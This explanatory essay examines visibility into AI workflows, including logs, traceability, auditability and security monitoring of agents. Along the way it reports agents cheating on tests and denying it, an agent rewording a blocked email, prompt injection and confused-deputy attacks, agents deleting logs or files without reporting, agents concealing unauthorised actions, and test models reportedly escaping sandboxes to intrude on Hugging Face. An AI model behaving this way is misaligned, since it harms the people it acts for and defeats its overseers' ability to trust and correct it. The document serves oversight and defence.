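# Visibility into AI Workflows and the Case That Trustworthy Deployment Requires It

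## What an AI workflow is and what can be seen of it

An AI workflow is the sequence of steps from a request to a result when an AI system does part of the work. It includes the instructions people write, the data software fetches, every call to a model, every action the model triggers in other programs, and any approval a person gives. Visibility into a workflow means having information about who uses the AI system, where, why and how, and what the system does in use. Security agencies, regulators and researchers increasingly tell organisations that they need this information if they are to let AI systems make decisions or act for them.

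The provider builds or supplies the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own business. For example, if a bank rents a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) from a technology company, the bank is the deployer and the company is the provider. Each has information about the workflow that the other lacks.

Much of the recent concern is about agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out several steps, using tools, with limited human direction. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom distinguish agents, which connect to other software and act, from generative AI, which makes text or images for a person to use. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite a mid-2025 McKinsey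 survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, though they warn that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. They also use words like "choose" as shorthand for a computation, without making any claim about intentions, which is a sensible way to read the word throughout this subject.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that company security developed around boundaries, such as who may enter a network and which data may leave it. With an agent, the risk is inside the workflow, in sequences of actions that are each permitted. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send messages to outside addresses, but sending a message right after reading the file may be a leak, which checking each action separately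 could miss.

### Two cases

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email on behalf of a member of staff. A day later, the person who received the email complains that it revealed details the company should have kept private. The company has to find out what the agent did, where the information came from and whether anybody approved the email. Nian and colleagues argue that in most agent systems now in use, nobody could answer these questions with confidence.

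The other case is a model that scores loan applications. A lender enters an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, the model returns a score, and the applicant is refused because the score is below the lender's cut-off. The model is hardly an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) puts systems that mainly predict, without acting in the world, at the low end of its scale of agency. The workflow is a single call to one model, and the lender could store all the inputs and outputs in one spreadsheet row, but the applicant would still want to know why they were refused.

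### The parts of a workflow and who can see them

The email agent has more parts than the loan model, so it serves better for a tour.

| Part | In the email agent | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The company's standing rules for the agent; the employee's request | The deployer |
| Context | Everything the model receives in one call | The deployer, if it keeps a copy |
| Retrieved data | Customer records; the outside service's reply | The deployer, if it keeps a copy |
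| Model output | The draft; requests to use tools | The deployer |
| Stated reasoning | Text the model writes about its own thinking | The provider in full; the deployer at most a summary, with the largest providers |
| Internal computation | The arithmetic that produces each word | The provider can record it; nobody can yet read it in full |
| Tools | The customer database; the mail program | The deployer; each outside tool's operator sees its own share |
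| Memory | Notes kept from earlier runs | Whoever hosts the store, often the deployer |
| Sub-agents | A helper agent that looks up the records | The deployer, if the software links the helper's record to the main one |
| Human approval | The employee's go-ahead | The deployer, if the software records it |

The conditions in the right-hand column matter. Chan and colleagues note that whoever runs the system can in principle access all its inputs, but may decide not to collect or store them out of respect for users' privacy. That decision could make an attack on the email agent harder to investigate. Text from a web search or an outside service goes straight into the model's context, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker can plant commands in it, a technique called indirect prompt injection. If the outside service's reply contained a line telling the model to include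 account details, the company would need the stored reply to find that line.

Tool calls, in which a model requests that other software do something such as query a database or send an email, raise a similar difficulty. An outside service has a record of little beyond the calls that reached it, so only the deployer is in a position to see how one call led to the next. Even the deployer's record may be incomplete. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. They also imagine a run in which a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent reworded it and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. An investigator who sees only the database query and the final email cannot tell whether the agent got around a rule.

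Sub-agents make actions even harder to trace. Some agents can start others to handle part of a task, and Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had done so. An investigator needs the delegation chain, the line of authority from a person through one or more agents to the tool that acted. Tallam finds that existing permission systems typically keep only the most recent caller in this chain. In the email case, the company would have the name of the helper agent that fetched the customer record, but no link to the employee whose request started it.

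A deployer could collect all of that information with better software, but better software would not let it inspect the model. In their case study of HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product of the platform and the business customer. The platform cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect the behaviour of the underlying model. Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, so a third company is also involved.

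Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The largest providers do not give deployers this stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, though it seems the obvious place to find out why the email agent put a customer's details into its draft. *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for developers who use its Claude models, explains that no setting returns the raw text. A deployer can get a summary written by a separate model. On the newest models, unless the deployer requests that summary, the response contains only an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The deployer sends the copy back unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from where it stopped. A prompt that tries to get the model to include its reasoning in the ordinary answer may be refused.

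OpenAI similarly hides the reasoning text of its GPT models, provides summaries only on request, and gives the deployer a count of the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) used for reasoning. A company could therefore pay for eight thousand tokens of reasoning that its agent produced before drafting the email, without being able to read any of them. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes an encrypted record that accompanies every step of reasoning and a summary that may be empty. Anthropic says it summarises reasoning partly to prevent misuse. OpenAI mentions distillation, the training of one model on another's output, as a reason for restricting how customers reuse the encrypted reasoning. A deployer that runs an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, on its own machines can keep the raw reasoning text.

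Whoever runs a model can record every number in the computation that produces its text, but the numbers are hard to understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and they expect it may widen as models grow. By mid-2024, researchers could extract recognisable features, meaning patterns of internal activity that correspond to some concept, from models with billions of parameters. But Barez and colleagues leave open whether current methods are enough for the failures that matter most to safety, and no provider can yet inspect the model behind the email agent and read off why it wrote what it did.

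Staufer and colleagues examined how much of the visible part 30 widely used agents showed at the end of 2025. Ten gave detailed traces of the agent's actions and visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use, and twelve offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a limit. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies and did not test the agents, so a product may record more than its maker advertises. For many of the business products, they could not establish whether customers can monitor individual runs.

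### Terms for seeing, recording and explaining

Writers on this subject use eight words whose everyday meanings overlap, and many arguments about AI oversight come from people meaning different things by them.

Transparency is a general term for making information about an AI system available to someone. The term is vague unless it is clear what information is available and to whom. For example, a lender that publishes the list of data fields its loan model uses is transparent to applicants about the model's inputs, but the list doesn't show an applicant what happened to her own form.

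Visibility concerns a system in use. Chan and colleagues, who popularized the term for agents, preferred it to "transparency" because they thought it was somewhat more common among regulators. But the two terms can differ in meaning. If the provider published everything about how it trained the model behind the email agent, that would be transparency, but the company would still not know what its agent sent on Tuesday afternoon.

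A log is a time-stamped record of events, with entries such as "14:02, email sent." Observability is the ability to work out a running system's condition from the data it emits, and a system can produce many log entries without it. If the email agent begins sending its messages an hour late, an engineer who has only a list of sending times can see the delay but not its cause. With observability, the engineer can find out that the outside service is failing and the agent keeps retrying. The data needed for this often comes as a trace, a linked record of one run made up of spans, each of which records one step.

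Traceability is the ability to follow a result back through the steps and data that led to it. For the email agent, this means tracing the offending sentence to the customer record that supplied it. Good observability does not guarantee traceability. Charts may show that the agent ran all day without an error or a delay, even though nobody can establish where the sentence came from.

Now suppose the company does trace the sentence to its source, but keeps the trace in a database that any administrator can edit. Staff can follow the trace, but an outside investigator has no particular reason to believe it. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to establish what was done, whether it was allowed and who was responsible. One way to make records trustworthy is to make them tamper-evident, so that people can detect later changes. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions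 for auditability and distinguish it from auditing and accountability. Auditing is the work of reconstructing and judging what a system did. Accountability is the goal, and it means that somebody can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not.

Explainability is the ability to give a person understandable reasons for an output, by whatever method. In the loan example, the lender may hold a complete and tamper-evident record of the application, the model version, the score and the cut-off. This record is excellent evidence that the refusal followed procedure, but the applicant cannot learn from it what in her application lowered the score.

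Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation, and also the degree to which people can understand that computation. A lender can give a limited explanation of a model's score without looking inside the model, for instance by changing one entry on the form at a time and seeing how the score changes.

"Explainability" and "interpretability" have no settled meaning in the field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes close to swapping them. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that NIST is now revising, explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability refers to the meaning of its output in light of the system's purpose. In this scheme, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why". A company that reads a NIST-based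 policy alongside a paper by interpretability researchers should check how each uses the two terms.

### Three questions

After the email incident, Nian and colleagues want to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The last two can be treated as one question for most purposes, because working out whether an action was allowed usually means finding out who had the authority to allow it. They don't ask why the model made its choice, which is what the applicant with the refused loan cares about most. The two cases therefore raise three questions: what happened, was it allowed, and why did the model choose it?

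Agents are well suited to the first in one respect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can design them to produce detailed records automatically, which arguably makes their actions more legible than those of human agents. With such a record, the company can establish which customer's details entered the context, which draft came out, and whether an employee approved it. It can then compare the record with its own rules and the permissions it gave the agent to settle whether the email was allowed.

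*Governing AI Agents* nonetheless calls current agents black boxes. The model may have misread its instructions, followed a habit from its training, or obeyed a command planted in the outside service's reply. Even a stored copy of that command would prove only that the model received it. Tallam deliberately limits an architecture for controlling agents to the actions that people delegate to them, leaving aside the model's behaviour. Records can answer the first two questions, but whether anything can answer the third is a separate matter.

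## The argument that trust requires visibility

Trust is a state of mind, and it can be misplaced. An employee may trust the email agent because it has never embarrassed her, but the agent is trustworthy only if it will do what people rely on it to do. People who call for visibility into AI workflows often say that it builds trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) distinguish trust from trustworthiness in medical software and warn of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a decision-support system is.

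*Governing AI Agents* combines a claim about each. Without visibility, it argues, consumers are unlikely to entrust agents with consequential activities, and policymakers will lack assurance that agents operate safely. The prediction about consumers may be wrong. The agents in which Staufer and colleagues found little or no usage monitoring are widely used all the same. The point about assurance is stronger, because it concerns evidence. Stated in those terms, the argument has four premises:

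1. An organisation has good reason to rely on a system only if it has evidence that the system acts as intended in the conditions of use.
2. Testing before release cannot supply all of that evidence, because inputs, tools and outside services change.
3. The rest of the evidence must come from records of the system in use.
4. To correct faults and assign responsibility, an organisation needs records that identify what the system did and who authorised it.

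The conclusion is that trustworthy deployment requires visibility. The first three premises are about deciding whether to rely on a system, and the fourth is about what to do when it fails, so a critic can reject one part and keep the other. Security teams apply the same reasoning to attacks, and some laws impose duties that match parts of it. Nian and colleagues argue that accountability depends on auditability, which is close to the fourth premise.

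Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) make a recent version of the argument in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, using the example of an agent that answers customers' emails. The agent would first make recommendations to a person, then share the work, then act alone on limited tasks under review, and finally act more freely within set policies. It would move to each new stage only after it had proved reliable at the previous one, and the company would need records to establish that. They offer this example as an illustration and do not test whether agents managed this way make fewer mistakes.

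### Why testing before release falls short

Chan and colleagues focus on agents in use because tests before release do not account for what users and deployers do afterwards. They may train the model further, connect it to new tools, or add software that gives it memory and helps it plan. In the email agent example, the provider tested the model alone, but the company runs it with a customer database, its own standing rules and an outside service that could change next month.

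How often agents cheat also depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If a company switched its email agent from one of these Google models to the other, its experience with the old model would be a poor guide to the new one.

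A company could use these test figures to choose a model, but they do not measure how often that model would cheat with the company's own data, tools and rules. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which also makes it hard for a company to judge how closely the scenarios resemble its own work.

Some harms develop too slowly to appear in any test. Chan and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens applications, conducts interviews, makes the final decision and then assesses the performance of the people it hired. A bias in such an agent could become entrenched before anyone noticed, and its worst effects might be apparent only to someone who compared many companies.

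### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues propose three kinds of measure for learning what agents do in use, each with lighter and more intrusive versions.

An agent identifier lets other parties know that an AI agent is involved in an interaction. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to another program. The least intrusive version shows only that some agent was involved. A more intrusive one identifies a particular agent and comes with an "agent card", which might list the agent's goals, tools and permissions, test results for the underlying model, and the people and companies responsible. If the email agent's message carried such an identifier, the recipient would know that software had sent it, and a regulator who received a complaint could find the deployer.

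Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, usually with other software, and flagging or blocking problems. It doesn't require anyone to store the activity, which matters to businesses that don't want a provider to hold their data. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes harmful messages in a chat application without keeping the chats. But the monitor has to act immediately, so it works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending out account numbers. More intrusive monitoring combines information from several agents, which is necessary to detect a group of them colluding to raise prices. After a warning, the deployer could pause the agent until its user confirms the action, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud.

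Activity logs keep an agent's inputs and outputs for later study, either in full or only as summaries or samples. Detailed logs make it easier to trace a harm to its source, but they cost more to keep and analyse, and they reveal more about users. To catch slow harms like those of the hiring agent, a deployer may have to keep logs long after it has shut the agent down.

Chan and colleagues leave open how much visibility should be compulsory. They suggest collecting more information when the activity is riskier, and giving each party only the access it needs, such as totals instead of individual records. They point out that if agents act for people in many parts of life, information about an agent may amount to information about its user.

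All three measures are easiest to apply when a deployer runs the agent for its users. But people can download a model and run an agent on their own machines, or build one from several companies' systems so that no single company sees much of it. Someone with bad intentions might do this to avoid detection. Chan and colleagues consider two ways to extend visibility to such decentralised deployments. Companies that rent out computing power could look for very large deployments and ask those customers to prove they have visibility measures in place. Banks and other online services could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer, though an agent might get around this by using the website as a person would.

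Either approach could concentrate power. A few companies supply most rented computing power, so if they monitored their customers, they would monitor much of society. If useful services admitted only agents from certified deployers, people would feel pressure to use those deployers, including any that log far more than they need to. Chan and colleagues discuss gentler options, such as voluntary standards, free software for adding identifiers, and reduced liability for users who comply. They call for more research on the measures and do not recommend adopting them immediately.

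The four premises give a company grounds for seeing what its own email agent does, but they do not justify a cloud company or a government watching other people's agents. That requires the further premise that protecting third parties outweighs the risk of surveillance.

### Reliability without understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong. These cases suggest that carefully measured good results can justify relying on something nobody understands.

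Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend this view for medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They list four kinds of evidence for its reliability: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is only an artefact of the model, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. They doubt that using a second algorithm to explain the first can solve the problem, because the second is also opaque and the doctor would need a reason to believe its explanation.

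This is a good argument against the claim that nobody should rely on a system without understanding it. But the first premise requires only evidence that the system acts as intended, and Durán and Jongsma describe such evidence. One of the four kinds they list, the history of successes and failures, is a record of use. They also hold that a reliable output does not determine what to do. If an algorithm correctly warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

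Véliz and colleagues reply that reliability can lapse. They imagine an algorithm that has learned to predict severe cancer when a scan is unclear and the patient comes from a postcode with a toxic factory. At first, it is right to do so. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still makes the same prediction, so surgeons may remove tumours that would never have threatened the patients' health. Aspirin, in contrast, works the same way every year. An algorithm's good track record therefore needs renewing, as the second and third premises imply. But Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would expose this overtreatment, so even a complete log of the algorithm's diagnoses would not be enough.

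### Counting results instead of recording steps

Evidence from use does not have to include every step. A lender can compare the loan model's scores with how many borrowers later defaulted, and the company with the email agent can count complaints. These statistics are cheaper to collect than detailed logs and intrude less on privacy, but they miss some errors. The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and people don't complain about a leak they haven't noticed.

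Agents can also get a good result by a bad method. NIST reviewed test transcripts and found that some agents had solved tasks using information they would not have had in the realistic setting the test was supposed to imitate. A table of scores would count these runs as successes. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to check the full sequence of reasoning and actions in its own tests for actions that broke the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated without being prompted to, and that most would not admit it when asked. Asking an agent what it did is therefore a poor substitute for keeping a record.

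Both institutes caution that their reviews may miss cases, and AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. Reviewers can use records of steps to find some of the failures that don't show up in statistics on results. How much the records add depends on the task. If the result is easy to check and the method hardly matters, as when software sorts photographs by date, counting mistakes may be enough.

### Whether people meet the same standard

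A loan officer who explains why she refused an application may be mistaken about her own reasons. Perhaps she disliked the applicant's clothes. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They think the standard should depend on the stakes of the decision, not on whether a person or a machine makes it.

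This barely weakens the fourth premise, because organisations already ask people for what it requires. A lender expects a loan officer to sign her decision and follow a policy, even though it doesn't examine her brain. Chan and colleagues note that employers review their staff's performance, shareholders rely on audits, and citizens can request government records. If anything, an agent needs better records than an employee does. An employee can usually remember the next day what she did and why she thought she was allowed to. An agent has only what its software has stored, and any answer it gives about yesterday is newly generated text.

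The objection is stronger against a demand to see inside the model, since nobody can see inside a person's mind. Hill still defends a higher standard for AI in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Human decisions may be just as opaque, but Hill argues that the hidden processes behind them evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, so others know roughly what to expect. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. A model that decides on loans might discriminate in new ways that are harder to spot than a prejudiced loan officer's familiar ones.

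Gray Swan's results fit Hill's description of AI systems as diverse, though showing that people vary less would require testing them on the same scenarios. Hill also concedes that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, it changed slowly, and people had observed it for a long time. A company that has watched one unchanged model do one job for years is a little closer to that situation, and its records of that use could justify some of the tolerance that people already extend to one another.

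### Seeing without controlling

In their 2018 paper *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the idea that making a system visible is enough to hold it to account. Chan and colleagues cite the paper when conceding that visibility is not sufficient, because people harmed by agents may have no power to intervene, however much they know. For example, a lender could give the refused applicant the full record of her case and still offer her no way to appeal. Similarly, an employee could watch the email agent work and see the leak happen, but be unable to stop it.

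This objection doesn't refute the argument, which is only that visibility is necessary. But a company that presents a monitoring screen as proof that it has its agents under control is claiming more than the argument supports. It would also have to show that somebody can stop an agent, reverse its actions or compensate the people it harms.

### Three imagined systems

Imagine a sealed machine that sorts parcels by their printed labels. Nobody can look inside it or record its steps, but careful tests show that it makes one mistake in 10,000. The depot can reasonably rely on it as long as the labels don't change and misdirected parcels are easy to send on. Testing supplied the evidence, so the second premise is false of this machine, and the conclusion that trustworthy deployment requires visibility is too general. Now suppose a similar sealed machine scores loan applications. The economy changes,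 so the lender has to keep checking whether the scores still predict repayment. The lender also needs a record of each case to correct mistakes, because an overall error rate doesn't identify which applicants the machine scored wrongly.

A second company logs everything its email agent does but never reads the logs. After the recipient complains, the company can use them to work out what happened, so they serve the purpose in the fourth premise. Until then, the company has no more evidence that the agent is behaving well than if it had logged nothing. The logs might even make things worse if staff check fewer emails because they know the system records everything. Reading every entry is unrealistic, since agents work at a speed and scale that *Governing AI Agents* describes as defying traditional monitoring. The company could instead have people read a sample and use software to flag unusual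 runs.

In the third system, every step is permitted and the result is harmful. Faisal describes a similar case from Gray Swan's tests. An agent was asked to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If the agent had permission to delete files from the cache, each action would pass a permissions check. Even a full trace of the run might not reveal the harm to the other team, because the company would also need to know who was using the file. Chan and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale, where one agent that moves data around rapidly may be harmless but vast numbers of such agents could overload a system.

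### How far the argument reaches

On this argument, an organisation needs records that show who authorised an agent's actions and what effects those actions had, and somebody has to examine those records. The records need more detail where conditions change quickly or mistakes have serious consequences, and may need almost none for a machine like the parcel sorter.

It is less clear whether visibility includes an explanation of the model. Chan and colleagues explicitly distinguish visibility from explainability. Cheng and colleagues separate the two less sharply, because they include "reasoning traces" among the records meant to keep an agent's decisions explainable. These traces explain a decision only if the model's stated reasoning matches what led to it.

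The first three premises do not require an explanation, because a company can gather evidence about how an agent behaves without knowing why. Knowing the cause matters more for correcting faults, because it allows a better repair. If the email agent disclosed account details because the outside service's reply contained a planted command, the company could rerun the task without the command, see whether the leak disappears, and filter such replies in future. If the cause was a habit the model learned in training, the company could still make the agent safer by switching models or requiring a person to approve every email. But without understanding the habit, it wouldn't know whether the same model would cause trouble in other tasks.

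The refused loan applicant has a different reason for wanting an explanation. Even if the loan model is reliable and the lender accepts full responsibility for its decision, she still doesn't know why it refused her. The argument doesn't show that she should know, because it lacks the premise that institutions owe people reasons for decisions that seriously affect them.

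## Why security teams need records of what AI systems do

Security teams have to plan for people who make an agent fail on purpose, as well as for accidental failures. An attacker who gains control of the email agent can read the customer database and send messages from an account that colleagues and customers trust. To stop the attacker, the company needs records that let it notice the intrusion and work out how far it went.

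The official case for keeping these records is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, announced on 30 April 2026. The guidance comes from six agencies across the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. An agent that reads customer records and sends emails to outsiders would probably not meet that standard.

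### Five kinds of risk

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job requires, as when a calendar assistant can read everybody's meetings. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine a customer support agent that checks permissions only when it starts. After an attacker compromises a connected scheduling tool, the agent keeps relying on the old approvals. Behaviour risks include an agent pursuing its goal in a way nobody wanted, such as by disabling security updates because they require a restart. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. A small fault in how agents hand over work can make them repeat tasks, overload the system and accept one another's invented results as true.

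Accountability risks arise when it is hard to find out what caused an action. In the agencies' scenario, a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent together approve payments or update records, and the outcome is wrong. Each agent made a few narrow decisions, and the logs are fragmented, so investigators struggle to determine which decision caused the error. Running the task again may not reveal the cause, because a model can act differently on the same prompt.

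The search is also harder when a tool runs outside the systems the company monitors, because the log then shows that the agent called the tool but not what the tool did with the data. A model may also fill a gap in the retrieved data with something from its training, usually without marking it. An investigator reading the email agent's message might therefore search the retrieved data for the source of a sentence that came from the model's training.

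A poor record of an AI system's actions can leave a company unable to tell whether a bad payment came from excessive access, a faulty set-up, the model's own behaviour or an attack on a connected tool, and each of these causes needs a different fix.

### What the agencies want organisations to monitor

The agencies recommend monitoring all of an agent's inputs, outputs and internal processes, including its prompts, tool calls, use of memory, reasoning, decisions and actions. They also want organisations to log every change to an agent's identity or privileges, and to record which tools it used and what information it retrieved, in a form that people can read.

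They also recommend software that flags differences between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour. For example, the email agent might write that it will look up one customer's order and then retrieve 400 customer records. That mismatch is worth investigating even if the agent's stated intentions don't reliably predict its actions. A match is less informative, because an agent's statements and actions can agree while both serve an attacker.

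Some of this advice is hard for deployers to follow because the largest providers may give them only a summary of the agent's reasoning to compare with its actions. The agencies also recommend using interpretability tools to make the reasoning behind decisions observable, but current tools can't reliably do this.

The records also need protection from the agent. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad permission to change files so it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its own permissions allow both, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group.

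The agencies therefore advise organisations to isolate agents so that they cannot write to logs, leaving other software to record what they do. A person should review and approve any request to delete logs. The agencies also suggest using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against the system's logs. Tamper-evident storage would help investigators detect changes that got past these controls.

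Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, describes a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can take an unauthorised action and then try to conceal it. In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations but encourage the agent to conceal the rest more thoroughly. Random checks may therefore deter misconduct only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it. This is a theoretical prediction, and real agents may not respond to incentives as the model assumes.

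### A log that looks legitimate

Even an unaltered log can mislead. The agencies describe an organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. For convenience, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and sends the agent carefully worded requests, which lead it to change contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alarm because the agent has permission to take them.

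Security specialists call this pattern, in which a program with high privileges acts for somebody who lacks them, a "confused deputy". The audit log attributes every action to the trusted agent, so the entries look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to detect the fraud.

An invented payment shows what was missing.

| Field | Basic log | Fuller log |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 10:42, approved £48,000 to a supplier | The same |
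| Who acted | Procurement agent | The same |
| Who asked | Not recorded | The delivery-tracking tool; no employee in the chain |
| Under what authority | "Allowed" | Permission to pay invoices that a purchasing manager submits |
| Tool version | Not recorded | Delivery tracker 2.4, which is not on the approved list |

The basic log is accurate but misleading, because a reader assumes that the company wanted any payment its agent made. The fuller log shows that the request came from a tool that shouldn't be ordering payments, and that the permission didn't cover it. Following the agencies' recommendations would provide much of this information. They want agents to delegate authority only with an expiry time and a recorded chain of who granted it, and organisations to restrict agents to approved versions of tools.

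The extra fields would not expose every attack. If the attacker had taken over the tracking company's servers, the version number might not have changed. It is even harder to establish who asked because, as in the email case, a record that the tool's reply reached the model doesn't prove that the model acted on it.

Suppose an employee had asked the agent when a delivery would arrive, and the attacker's command came back with the answer. The log might then list the employee as the person who asked. The record of authority would be more useful, since a question about a delivery date doesn't authorise a payment of £48,000, but a person or program would have to compare the question with the payment.

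### Incidents in which records helped or failed

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The work took hours rather than the usual days.

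They had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. They switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, also noticed in the log that the agent had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the action. He concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Most of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions failed.

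Hugging Face could not tell from its own records which model was responsible for the intrusion. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models were responsible. During internal tests of hacking ability, the models had escaped their isolated computers and searched other companies' systems for solutions to their tasks. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI's investigators connected it to the escape. They later used improved monitoring software to re-examine stored runs, including the models' reasoning.

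Even then, the reconstruction was incomplete. In OpenAI's August timeline, an agent recovered Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site as early as May.

Providers can also find misuse by outsiders. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company's threat intelligence team identified and disrupted. Victims seldom have access to the evidence the provider holds, so their investigations may depend on what the provider keeps and chooses to share.

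OpenAI customers' audit logs silently stopped recording some events. According to OpenAI, its engineers split a large service into smaller ones in November 2025 and left out a setting that one of the new services needed to publish log entries. A separate fault disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of entries. It discovered the problem only when customers complained, and fixed it on 19 February 2026.

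The lost events included the creation and deletion of API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI could rebuild some entries from other databases, but the field that identified who had acted cannot be recovered. A customer investigating a suspicious key from January might never learn who created it. The procurement log lacked the same information.

The audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, had a gap that was harder to notice because most entries were correct. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened the file. Pistachio sells security training and monitoring, and its researcher found the fault in July 2025 while testing a product. Microsoft fixed it in August but told Pistachio that it did not plan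 to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the repair and reported in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) that the log now listed the files. The repair doesn't add the missing entries to old logs, so a missing entry in a log from before August 2025 doesn't prove that nobody read a file through Copilot.

A similar fault affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that four kinds of administrative change left no record, although Microsoft had documented them as logged. Microsoft fixed all four, but in later tests two again appeared in the log only irregularly or not at all. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software, so it benefits when customers doubt Microsoft's logs, but its test is easy to repeat because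 it only involves performing an action that should be logged, waiting a day, and looking for the entry.

### AI use that the organisation does not know about

Even a perfect log covers only the systems connected to it. Employees also use AI tools that their organisation has not approved and does not know about, which security staff call "shadow AI". An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a public chatbot for help with a reply has created a small AI workflow, and the company may have no record of it.

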